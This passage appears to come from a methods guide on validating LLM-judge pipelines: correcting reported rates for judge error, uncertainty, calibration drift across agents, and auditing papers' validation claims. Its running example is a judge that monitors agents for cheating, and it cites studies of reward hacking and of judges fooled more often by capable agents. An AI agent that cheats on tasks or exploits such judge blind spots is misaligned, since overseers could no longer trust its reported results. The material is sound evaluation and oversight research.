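The formulas above assume independent verdicts, so they overstate the evidence when many verdicts come from one run or many runs use the same task.

Anglin describes a standard adjustment. It needs the average number of verdicts per run, *B*, and the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between runs. The effective number of verdicts is:

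effective number = number of verdicts / (1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1))

Every verdict counts in full if *ρ* is 0, but if *ρ* is 1, each run counts as a single verdict because all its verdicts are right or wrong together.

The judge of financial spreadsheets gave 1,152 verdicts on 12 workbooks, or 96 per workbook. The study doesn't report *ρ*, but even a modest value of 0.1 would make the divisor 10.5 and leave the equivalent of about 110 independent verdicts. A value of 0.02 would leave about 400. Anglin recommends a further reduction when there are few clusters. With 12 workbooks, this would lower the 110 to about 87.

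This is a strong reason for a team with a fixed budget to label a few verdicts on each of many runs, and to spread the runs over many tasks. Grading the same run several times helps measure consistency but adds hardly any evidence about accuracy on other runs.

### Weighting a sample that was not random

Weighting can change the measured sensitivity a great deal. Return to the judge that flagged 20 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers confirm cheating in 15 of the 20, then read 100 random unflagged runs and find 2 more cases. In the labelled sample, the judge caught 15 of 17, or 88%. But the 100 runs represent 980, so each missed case counts as 9.8:

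sensitivity = 15 / (15 + 2 × 9.8) = 43%

The weighted estimate is right on average but very imprecise. Finding two missed cases in a sample of 100 unflagged runs is compatible with anything from about 5 to 69 missed cases among all 980, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 18% and 74%. Reading more unflagged runs would help the team more than refining the formula.

In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used weighting to check a judge of agents that operate desktop software. The judge scores each run from 0 to 1, and the researchers accept runs that score at least 0.75, so success is the positive class. For each of 16 applications, they drew 30 accepted runs and 30 rejected runs. Three annotators labelled all 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores.

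Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were full successes and the other 5 were partial ones. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 were actually full successes. The judge had not accepted exactly half of the runs in each application, so Shi and colleagues weighted the results by its true acceptance rate. For Chrome, where the judge accepted 53% of runs, the annotators agreed with all 30 acceptances and 27 of the 30 rejections:

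weighted agreement = 0.53 × 30/30 + 0.47 × 27/30 = 95.3%

Across all applications, weighted agreement was 97.0%. Unweighted agreement was almost the same, at 96.9%, because the acceptance rates were all between 46% and 59%, so an equal split was already close to the actual one.

The paper's "false-negative rate" of 5.2% (25/480) is the share of rejected runs that had succeeded. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of successful runs that the judge rejected. Applying the same weights to the published counts, and treating the applications as equally common, gives a miss rate of about 4.6%. The two figures are close here only because the judge accepted about half of the runs.

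The results support the judge more strongly overall than in any one application. The annotators confirmed all 30 acceptances in 12 of the 16 applications, but the error rate in each of those could still be as high as 9.5%.

Weighting matters more when the sample's mix is further from the real one. The judge in *CompOrca* (2026) labels whether answers in a large training corpus comply with the user's request. On a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, it agreed with people on 97.3% of the answers it called compliant and 86.7% of those it called non-compliant, or 92.0% overall. Weighting the results to match the corpus raises overall agreement to 97.2%. That is a fair estimate for the whole corpus, but it mostly reflects the compliant answers, which get nearly all of the weight. Anyone using the non-compliant labels can expect about one in eight to be wrong.

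Kim (2026) takes the idea further in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The judge rates every item, and people then rate a subsample, spending more effort on the kinds of item where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

### Correcting the reported rate

With good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a team can correct the reported rate for the grader's errors.

The judge's flags come from cheating runs that it catches and honest runs that it wrongly flags:

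reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

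Suppose the pipeline reports cheating in 6% of runs. A team that has tested the judge only on obvious fixtures, and seen it pass them all, might take both sensitivity and specificity to be 1. The formula then returns 6%. If labelled real runs show a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives:

true rate = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01/0.75 = 1.3%

The reported rate was four and a half times the true rate. In 1,000 runs, about 13 involve cheating. The judge flags 11 of those, but it also flags 49 of the 987 honest runs. A judge with this specificity would report a cheating rate of about 5% even if no agent cheated.

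Most of its flags are therefore wrong. If 1% of runs involve cheating, the judge's precision is:

precision = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0080/0.0575 = 14%

About six in seven flagged runs would be honest, so nobody should treat a flag from this judge as a finding until a person has read the run.

The correction can also produce an impossible answer. If the pipeline had reported 4%, the formula would give −1.3%. This usually means that the true rate is close to zero and the judge happened to raise fewer false alarms than expected, or that the specificity estimate is too low. The formula gives no answer when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. The food-ordering company's release gate had this problem, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

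### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A small difference in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. The reported 6% would become 0% with a specificity of 0.94 and 2.6% with a specificity of 0.96. Teams rarely know specificity to within one percentage point, so the corrected rate needs an interval that reflects this uncertainty.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate one. Their formula for the variance of the corrected rate adds up three sources of uncertainty:

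variance = [*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *T*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *R* is the reported rate in *n* graded runs and *T* is the corrected rate. The team estimated specificity, *Sp*, from *m*₀ labelled negatives and sensitivity, *Se*, from *m*₁ labelled positives.

Suppose the 6% came from 2,000 runs, and the team labelled 200 honest runs and 50 cheating ones. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 5.2%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 5.0% to 7.1%, almost entirely above that range. In their simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value except at a few rates, while corrected ones did so about 95% of the time.

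Nearly nine-tenths of the variance in this example comes from the specificity, and hardly any from the sensitivity, so the team should label more honest runs. With 1,000 of them instead of 200, the interval would narrow to between 0% and 3.7%. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing the labels, which here gives nearly eight honest runs for each cheating one. A team that mainly wants to know how much cheating the judge misses should instead label as many cheating runs as it can find. A team should therefore decide which figure matters more before it starts labelling.

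Lee and colleagues also ask whether human labels alone would give a better estimate of the rate. Their formula implies that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of human labels on random runs. Even when both are 95%, human labels alone are more precise if the true rate is below about 6%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

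For rare behaviour such as cheating, labelling random runs can give a more precise estimate of the rate than correcting the judge's results. If the team had spent its 250 labels on random runs and found 3 cases, the Wilson interval would have been 0.4% to 3.5%, narrower than the corrected interval of 0% to 5.2%. The judge would still be useful for finding cases to investigate.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines both kinds of evidence. People label a random sample of the graded runs, and the team adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between their labels and the judge's verdicts. If the judge flagged 6.4% of the sample and people found cheating in 1.2%, the team would subtract 5.2 points from the reported 6% and get 0.8%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

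In Arawjo's formula, the gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in this example, at a true rate of 1.3%, the squared correlation is about 0.13, so the 250 labels would be equivalent to about 280. Arawjo considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to use this way, and recommends at least 0.4.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels on randomly chosen runs. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula also works with a sample that contains far more cheating than normal, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in use. The sampled cheating runs must therefore be typical of cheating runs in general, and the honest ones typical of honest runs. This assumption is riskier when a team applies error rates measured on earlier agents to new ones.

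### Weak judges and borrowed error rates

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how the correction goes wrong. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the reported rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when *J* is 0.75 and 10 points when *J* is 0.1.

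Comparing two models or agents adds another danger. Labels are expensive, so a team may measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct the results for both. Fiedler calls this shared calibration. When both corrections use the same error rates, the specificity cancels out:

corrected difference = reported difference / *J*

This formula can't change which model is ahead unless the judge is worse than chance. If the judge puts the wrong model ahead, the formula makes that model's lead look larger.

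Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracy. The judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers.

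| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

Gemma was actually ahead in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction again put the wrong model ahead with false confidence.

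Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, the team would have seen the problem in advance from these figures. In maths they might have missed it, because the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, even though the shared correction wrongly made Gemma look significantly worse. When two models are nearly equal, a small difference in how well the judge assesses them can make one wrongly appear better.

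The models were small, and hiding the final answer made the judges' task harder, so the errors may be unusually large. But the algebra applies to any judge. A team that wants to say which of two agents cheats less should label runs from both. If *J* is low for either agent, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

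## When a validation stops applying

A judge's error rate depends on the judge, the agents it grades and the tasks they perform. If any of these changes, the error rate a team has measured may no longer apply.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point out that a validation can stop applying even when the prompts stay the same, because a new model may write in a different style and the judge may be biased towards that style. According to *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), anyone who reuses old labels has to assume that the labelled items come from the same distribution as the new ones, and that neither the judge nor the human raters have changed in the meantime.

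### The same judges on 35 coding agents

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested what happens when the judge stays fixed and the agents change. The main data are 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all using the same simple scaffold with different models and settings. For each of 250 software issues, a judge read the issue and the agent's patch (its proposed code change) and decided whether the patch resolved it. The software's own tests supplied the reference answer, which the judge did not see. Success is the positive class, so a false alarm is a failed patch that the judge accepts.

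Three judges completed the work. An outage stopped a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, after it had judged 87% of the patches, so Li reports its results separately.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Successful patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

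The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. Agents fail on different issues, which could explain part of this, so Li compared failed patches for the same issue. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' acceptance of its failures was still 0.82 on average. Judges accepted failures from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. They also accepted more of the capable agents' successful patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were less able to tell good patches from bad ones when the agent was more capable.

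A later test on eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands, found the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.94. It used the same 250 issues, so it extends the result to other agents but not to other tasks.

The cause is unclear. It is probably not that capable agents describe their work more persuasively, because the judges in the main test saw only the patch. In a randomised experiment, adding the agent's closing message changed the acceptance of failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

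Another possibility is that judges accept near misses, which should be more common on tasks that other agents can solve. Li found some support for this in AgentRewardBench's expert-labelled web runs. Judges accepted about 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. On SWE-bench, however, judges accepted far fewer failures on issues that many other agents had solved. A team that had learned the pattern from web tasks would have wrongly expected judges to accept more failures on those issues.

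### Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting the verdicts, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. The judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but they were less dependable on single upgrades. In eight comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three they missed an improvement that the tests detected.

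One of these upgrades changed the scaffold and settings used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests showed a 0.4-point drop in the success rate, with an interval for the change from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, and both intervals were entirely above zero.

The judges' errors detectably distorted the comparison in 32 of the 60 cases, compared with about 1% in simulations of judges with similar accuracy whose errors did not depend on the agent. This suggests that the judges treated versions differently. Their 11 disagreements with the tests are not in themselves evidence of this, because the simulated judges disagreed with the tests even more often, as inaccurate verdicts hide many real differences.

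Li then corrected each new version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the judge's error rates on the old version. This correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

### Why correction with old rates can backfire

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The old version succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 50% of its failures. The new version succeeds on 62%. The judge still accepts 90% of the successes, but it now accepts 60% of the failures because they look more convincing. The judge therefore reports these success rates:

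old version: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 74.0%

new version: 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.60 = 78.6%

The reported gain is 4.6 points, but the true gain is 2. Youden's *J* for the old version is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so a judge with unchanged error rates would have reported a gain of only 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points. The other 3.8 points come from the extra 10% of failures that the judge now accepts (0.38 × 10).

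The correction with the old rates gives:

new version, corrected: (0.786 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 71.5%

The old version's corrected rate is 60%, so the gain now appears to be 11.5 points. Dividing by 0.40 restored the 0.8 points to the true 2 points, but it also turned the spurious 3.8 points into 9.5.

If *s* is the part of the reported difference that comes from changed error rates, then:

error without correction = *s* − (1 − *J*) × true difference

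error with correction = *s*/*J*

The correction is more likely to help when the true difference is large, because the uncorrected judge then hides much of it.

| | Close versions | Very different versions |
|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 60% and 62% | 60% and 80% |
| True gain | 2 points | 20 points |
| Gain the judge reports | 4.6 points | 10 points |
| Gain after correction with old rates | 11.5 points | 25 points |
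| Error without correction | 2.6 points | 10 points |
| Error with correction | 9.5 points | 5 points |

Successive releases usually score close together. In Li's study, half of the version pairs differed by less than five points. Each judge's median *J* was between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by *J* magnified errors roughly three to five times.

Sampling noise explains only part of the increase in error. For simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction made the average error about 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges. The size of the increase also depended on the judge and the data. Claude Opus 5.5's average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it was able to judge. On the AgentRewardBench runs, the average error across evaluators rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

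### A judge that reversed a nine-point gap

The third part of the study compared two customer-service agents on TAU-bench, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on GPT-4o. Each attempted 155 tasks four times. By the benchmark's database check, Claude succeeded on 71.1% of retail attempts and GPT-4o on 62.0%. The verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, one of the four judges, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (interval 11.8 to 24.1). The other three judges' verdicts put Claude ahead, but by more than the database check did.

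The likely cause is a difference in how often the two models broke one rule. TAU-bench's written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, while GPT-4o did it much less often. The database check does not test for this rule, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy.

GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about 111 of them. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never cited the rule. Based on the published success rates, it rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted the 111, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's, so its use of this rule alone could account for the reversal.

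Whether the judge was wrong depends on what the evaluation should measure. It was poor at identifying completed tasks, but it may have been right about the policy. Either way, its error rates on GPT-4o would not have predicted its verdicts on Claude.

### Limits of the study

Li is the only author, and other researchers can't yet check the analysis because the code and individual verdicts are not public. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped design the study and analyse the data. The submissions differ in more than capability, so the link between capability and judge error may not be causal.

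The main uncertainty comes from using test results as the reference, because tests sometimes reject correct patches. If tests rejected correct patches from capable agents more often, some of the judges' apparent errors would be the tests' errors. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches alongside the software maintainers' fix. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, but no more often for capable agents. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the judges' average false-alarm rates by only two to four points.

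This makes faulty tests a less likely explanation, but GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes. Li has prepared 489 patches for two people to review blind, but neither has labelled any yet. So far, the evidence shows that the judges disagree with the tests more often for capable agents, but not how often the judges are wrong by human standards.

### What a fixed labelled set can detect

Many teams keep a set of labelled runs and have the judge model rescore it from time to time. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses such a set to work out why a quality score is falling. The product may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have changed the model without notice. The items and their human labels stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

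The method worked well on two real changes. It identified a changed judge in all 60 runs after a newer Gemini model replaced the old one, and in 110 of 120 runs after an edit made the scoring prompt stricter. It uses a statistical test designed for continuous checking. A conventional test repeated after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Some verdicts change by chance. When Jiapeng Li resubmitted 100 patches to the same three judges, between 9% and 14% of the verdicts differed from the originals. Teams should look for a shift in the error rates rather than treat each changed verdict as a sign of a problem.

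As Jiapeng Li points out, a fixed set can identify a changed judge because its cases stay the same, but for the same reason it can't detect errors on a new agent's output, which never enters the set. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of one coding agent's failed patches and 95.0% of another's. A fixed set built from the first agent's patches would keep showing a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%, even while the judge accepted nearly every failed patch from the second.

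A fixture suite is a fixed labelled set made of easy cases. If only the agent has changed, the suite gives the pipeline the same inputs as before, so it will keep passing whatever the new agent does. Even its evidence that the pipeline is connected can go out of date. If the new agent records tool calls in a different format, fixtures in the old format will still pass while the parser fails on every real transcript.

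The suite is more useful when the judge changes, but it can miss a large loss of accuracy. If a team replaced a judge that caught 95% of real cheating with one that caught 40%, as in the earlier example, there would still be a 90% chance that all ten obvious fixtures would pass.

### Cases in which calibration did transfer

Human labels collected for older models can still be useful for evaluating new ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, tested this on 20 models from Chatbot Arena. They treated each model in turn as new by hiding its human votes. Their method used the other 19 to learn how closely each LLM judge followed human preferences and how features of an answer biased that judge. It then placed the new model in the human ranking with an average error of 0.55 places.

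The method assumes that a judge's biases depend on those features in the same way for old and new models. The method's uncertainty estimates were less successful than its rankings. Its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, although uncertainty in the human scores may explain part of the shortfall.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calibrated two graders on AgentRewardBench by replacing their yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities of success, learned from three agents and tested on the fourth. This lowered the Brier loss, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, for both graders on all four agents.

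Jiapeng Li's study of the same collection measured something different, although its result seems to conflict with this one. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time. Treating its verdicts as certain gives a Brier loss of 0.15. Replacing them with probabilities of 85% and 15% lowers the loss to about 0.13, even if the calibration contains no information about the new agent. Calibration can therefore improve predictions for single runs without improving the comparison between agents. Huang also limits the finding to these four agents and their shared tasks.

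Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new model with a small labelled sample, and reusing the calibration only if its average error is close to zero. In their test, calibration transferred to three variants of the original system. It failed for a fourth variant, which they had designed to be unhelpful, and the check caught the failure. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the study does not show that calibration to human judgement would transfer.

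*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of 25 configurations of customer-service agents with simulated customers, adjusted the judge's scores for different types of customer. This raised the scores' rank correlation with task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but the repair failed on customer types left out of that data, where the correlation was only 0.68. The unadjusted judge was reliable when two agents' success rates differed by more than 10 points, favouring the worse agent in under 1% of pairs. When the rates were closer, it favoured the worse one in 31% of pairs.

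### When to collect new labels

A small sample can catch a large change in a judge's error rate but not a modest one. Suppose a judge accepted 10% of the old agent's failures. The team labels 50 failures from the new agent and plans to measure the error rates again if the judge accepted ten or more of them. If the rate is still 10%, the judge will reach that threshold only about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, the check will catch the change 96% of the time, but if it has risen to 15%, only 21% of the time. Passing the check is a good reason to keep using the judge for rough monitoring, but not to use the old error rates to correct a close comparison.

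The sample sizes in this table are rules of thumb based on that calculation.

| Event | What remains valid | Smallest sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | The human labels | Score the labelled runs with the new judge and recalculate both error rates. Label new runs if the team chose the judge by its results on this set |
| Edited rubric | The labels, if the definition is unchanged | Score the same runs again. If the definition changed, relabel them and test on about 50 new runs |
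| New agent generation | Error rates for the old agents | Send one new transcript through the whole pipeline, then label random runs until there are about 50 successes and 50 failures. For rare misconduct, read the flagged runs and 100 random unflagged ones |
| New task type | Error rates for the old tasks | Label a sample of the same size from the new tasks and report its error rates separately |
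| Longer transcripts | Error rates for shorter runs | Confirm that the software does not cut the transcripts, then label about 50 of the longest and compare the judge's errors with those on shorter runs |

A new judge is the cheapest change to revalidate because, as Fiedler notes, the team can run it on the existing labelled set without paying for more human labels.

Bodhwani and colleagues advise repeating a full check after a relevant change, rather than on fixed dates. This makes sense when labels are expensive, but a provider may change a judge without telling anyone. Teams should therefore also regularly re-score a fixed labelled set, which needs no new labels.

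Comparing two versions with similar scores requires new labels, even if nothing else has changed. Jiapeng Li recommends drawing tasks at random and labelling both versions' runs on each one. Prediction-powered inference can then use the judge's verdicts to narrow the confidence interval, but this saves little labelling work. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench, it reduced the interval's average width from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

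Comparing versions with similar scores also takes many tasks. Suppose two versions differ by five points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. Li estimates that a team would need to label about 778 tasks without a judge, or 613 with a fairly informative one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference on future tasks. Both figures exceed the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

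## How to judge a claim that a pipeline has been validated

Readers usually can't relabel a paper's runs, so they have to decide how far to trust the grader from a paragraph or two, often in an appendix. Many papers lack even that. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed text-generation papers from four language-processing conferences. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a language model as a judge, but only 16% compared a judge with people. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, 13 of which involved no human experts.

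If a paper does describe a check, the reader should first see whether the check covered the verdicts used to calculate the headline figure. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), judges make several small decisions that the pipeline combines into one label per response. The combined labels could be wrong even if most of the small decisions were right, so the researchers had people check those labels.

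### Eight questions

1. Who made the runs? The paper should name the agents and explain how the runs came about. If the builders wrote the cases, inserted the faults or told a model to misbehave, the results apply only to cases like those. The MBABench-2.0 paper reports its judge's results on hand-made examples and on agents' own workbooks separately, so readers can compare them.

2. Who labelled them? The builders, outsiders, a program or another model could each share some of the grader's mistakes. Readers can allow for this if the paper separates the results. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* used its first author, three volunteers and two AI models as raters, and reports the judge's agreement with each group.

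3. Did the labellers see the verdicts? Words such as "confirmed" and "reviewed" often mean that they did. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing brain scans, reports 96% agreement on 272 results. But its authors adjudicated each result "against the recorded automated verdict". They probably saw the verdict first, so the 96% may be too high.

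4. Did the builders tune the grader on these runs? A good description explains when they froze the grader and which runs they had looked at by then. *LLJ Cards* also asks them to report which models and prompts they tried, how each did, and why they stopped. If a paper mentions none of this, its accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high.

5. How did they choose the runs? Yang and colleagues used language models to pick out papers on text generation. They first checked 110 papers that the models had accepted, and found a recall of 0.98. This reveals little about misses, because a paper that the models had wrongly rejected could not be in the sample. The researchers therefore also drew 120 rejected papers, and both annotators agreed with the rejection in 117 cases.

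6. How many positives and negatives were there? The first check in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* included only six fabricated citations, too few to measure sensitivity. The second included 73, of which the pipeline caught 57 (78%, with an interval from 67% to 86%). This is a raw count from a sample with extra fabrications, so sensitivity on the whole collection could differ. Many verdicts on a few runs also count for less than they seem to.

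7. Does the paper report both misses and false alarms? A single accuracy figure can hide many misses, as it did for the panel of models in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*.

8. Do the agents and tasks match the ones the reader wants to grade? *LLJ Cards* warns that people often assume earlier studies have validated a judge for every setting. The study of 35 coding agents shows how risky this is, because the same judge's false-alarm rate differed greatly from one agent to another.

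Missing verdicts can also change which judge ranks higher. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, separately reports how often its judges returned a readable verdict and how often they agreed with people. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of 997 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5%, but only of the 973 responses on which it gave a valid verdict. If the other 24 count as errors, its agreement falls to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.

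Authors can make all this easier to check by including a checklist. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, has one modelled on the reporting of medical tests. The checklist shows, for example, that three physicians labelled responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges' verdicts were, and that the researchers built a separate set with extra positives to measure sensitivity. It also includes the exclusion of one rater's unreliable answers.

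### Matching the wording to the evidence

The word "validated" can describe any of the following results.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Runs end to end" | Fixtures pass through every stage and change the reported figure as expected | The stages are connected for inputs like these. The result gives no error rate |
| "Detects inserted faults of these kinds" | Results for each kind of fault, with sound cases for comparison | The judge can recognise these faults. It may miss more of the faults that agents produce themselves |
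| "Agrees with the builders' labels" | Real runs that the builders labelled, preferably without seeing the verdicts | The judge applies the definition much as the builders do. Both may share a mistake |
| "Has these error rates on independently labelled runs of this kind" | A frozen grader, a random or weighted sample of real runs, blind labels from outsiders, and both error rates with intervals | Similar runs should have similar error rates, and a team can use them to correct a reported figure. New agents or tasks need a new check |

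A reader can replace "validated", "reliable" or "robust" with the strongest wording the evidence supports, then check whether the paper's conclusion still follows.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) states the limits of its own validation. Its authors planted errors in scientific papers and used a panel of language models to decide whether AI reviewers had found them. One author labelled every decision for one randomly chosen paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review. The author and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected. The paper calls this "evidence about the panel on one paper rather than a corpus-wide validation". It adds that nobody checked a second panel, which counts false positives and is the less reliable of the two.

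### SynthTools: a strong result on inserted faults

The researchers behind *SynthTools* conclude that their judge's 97% accuracy on simulated tool responses demonstrates "the robustness of the judge".

The 698 cases behind that figure come from two different tests. In the first, the researchers built 200 pairs of a tool call and a response, many deliberately mismatched, and checked them by hand. The other 498 are ordinary simulator outputs, which a program could grade because the data already contained the right responses. The last row of the table is calculated from the published mix of cases.

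| | Constructed pairs | Simulator outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 498 |
| Judge's errors | 3 | 15 |
| Judge's accuracy | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of a judge that accepts everything | 25% to 33% | about 98% |

The constructed pairs are a good test, because a judge that accepted everything would do badly on them. About 98% of the simulator outputs were right, so they are a poor test: accepting them all would have scored slightly higher than the judge did. The researchers excuse nine of the 15 errors as "overly strict", but rejecting a sound response is still an error.

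The outputs also came from the one type of call that doesn't need a judge, because a program can look up the right response. The project uses the judge on the other types.

The paper also reports a "0% false positive rate" without defining a positive. If a positive is a response that the judge flags as faulty, the nine overly strict verdicts are false positives and the rate can't be zero. The researchers more likely mean that the judge never accepted a faulty response, since their main concern is keeping bad data out of the training set. But the two tests included only roughly 140 to 160 faulty responses, so the judge could still accept about 2% of responses with these kinds of faults.

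There is weak evidence that the judge is too strict in use. People who checked 200 simulator responses of the other types found 94% correct, while the judge accepted 86% of a larger set. However, an appendix gives the judge's figure as 94% too, so the gap may be a reporting error. Labelling a sample of the responses the judge rejected would show whether it is too strict.

The evidence supports the claim that the judge detects inserted faults of these kinds. That may be all the project needs, because an unnecessary rejection usually leads only to another attempt. Training on the resulting data improved three small models on every benchmark reported, which is evidence that the data are useful but not that the judge is accurate. A claim of "robustness" would require tests on faults that the researchers had not planned for.

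### ANCHOR: a check of accepted runs

*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce training data for agents that operate desktop software. An agent starts from a point partway through a successful run and attempts a new task. A language model, called the verifier, then classifies each new run as a success (the positive class) or a failure, and the researchers discard the runs it rejects.

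To test the verifier, contractors labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 87 (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The test does well on several of the eight questions because the runs came from a real agent, the labellers were not the builders, and the researchers sampled the runs at random and reported an interval.

Wei and colleagues appear to have sampled only accepted runs for their audit, though their wording is ambiguous. They describe the audited runs as "automatically verified" and say that the audit should show whether the runs admitted by the filter are trustworthy. But they also say they sampled "after verification", which could mean from all the runs that the verifier had checked.

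If so, 87% is the verifier's precision, although the paper calls it accuracy. It doesn't measure how many successful runs the verifier rejected, or show whether the verifier helped. If 87% of all runs had succeeded before filtering, a verifier that accepted every run would also have scored 87%. Labelling 100 rejected runs, as Yang and colleagues did with their rejected papers, would address both problems.

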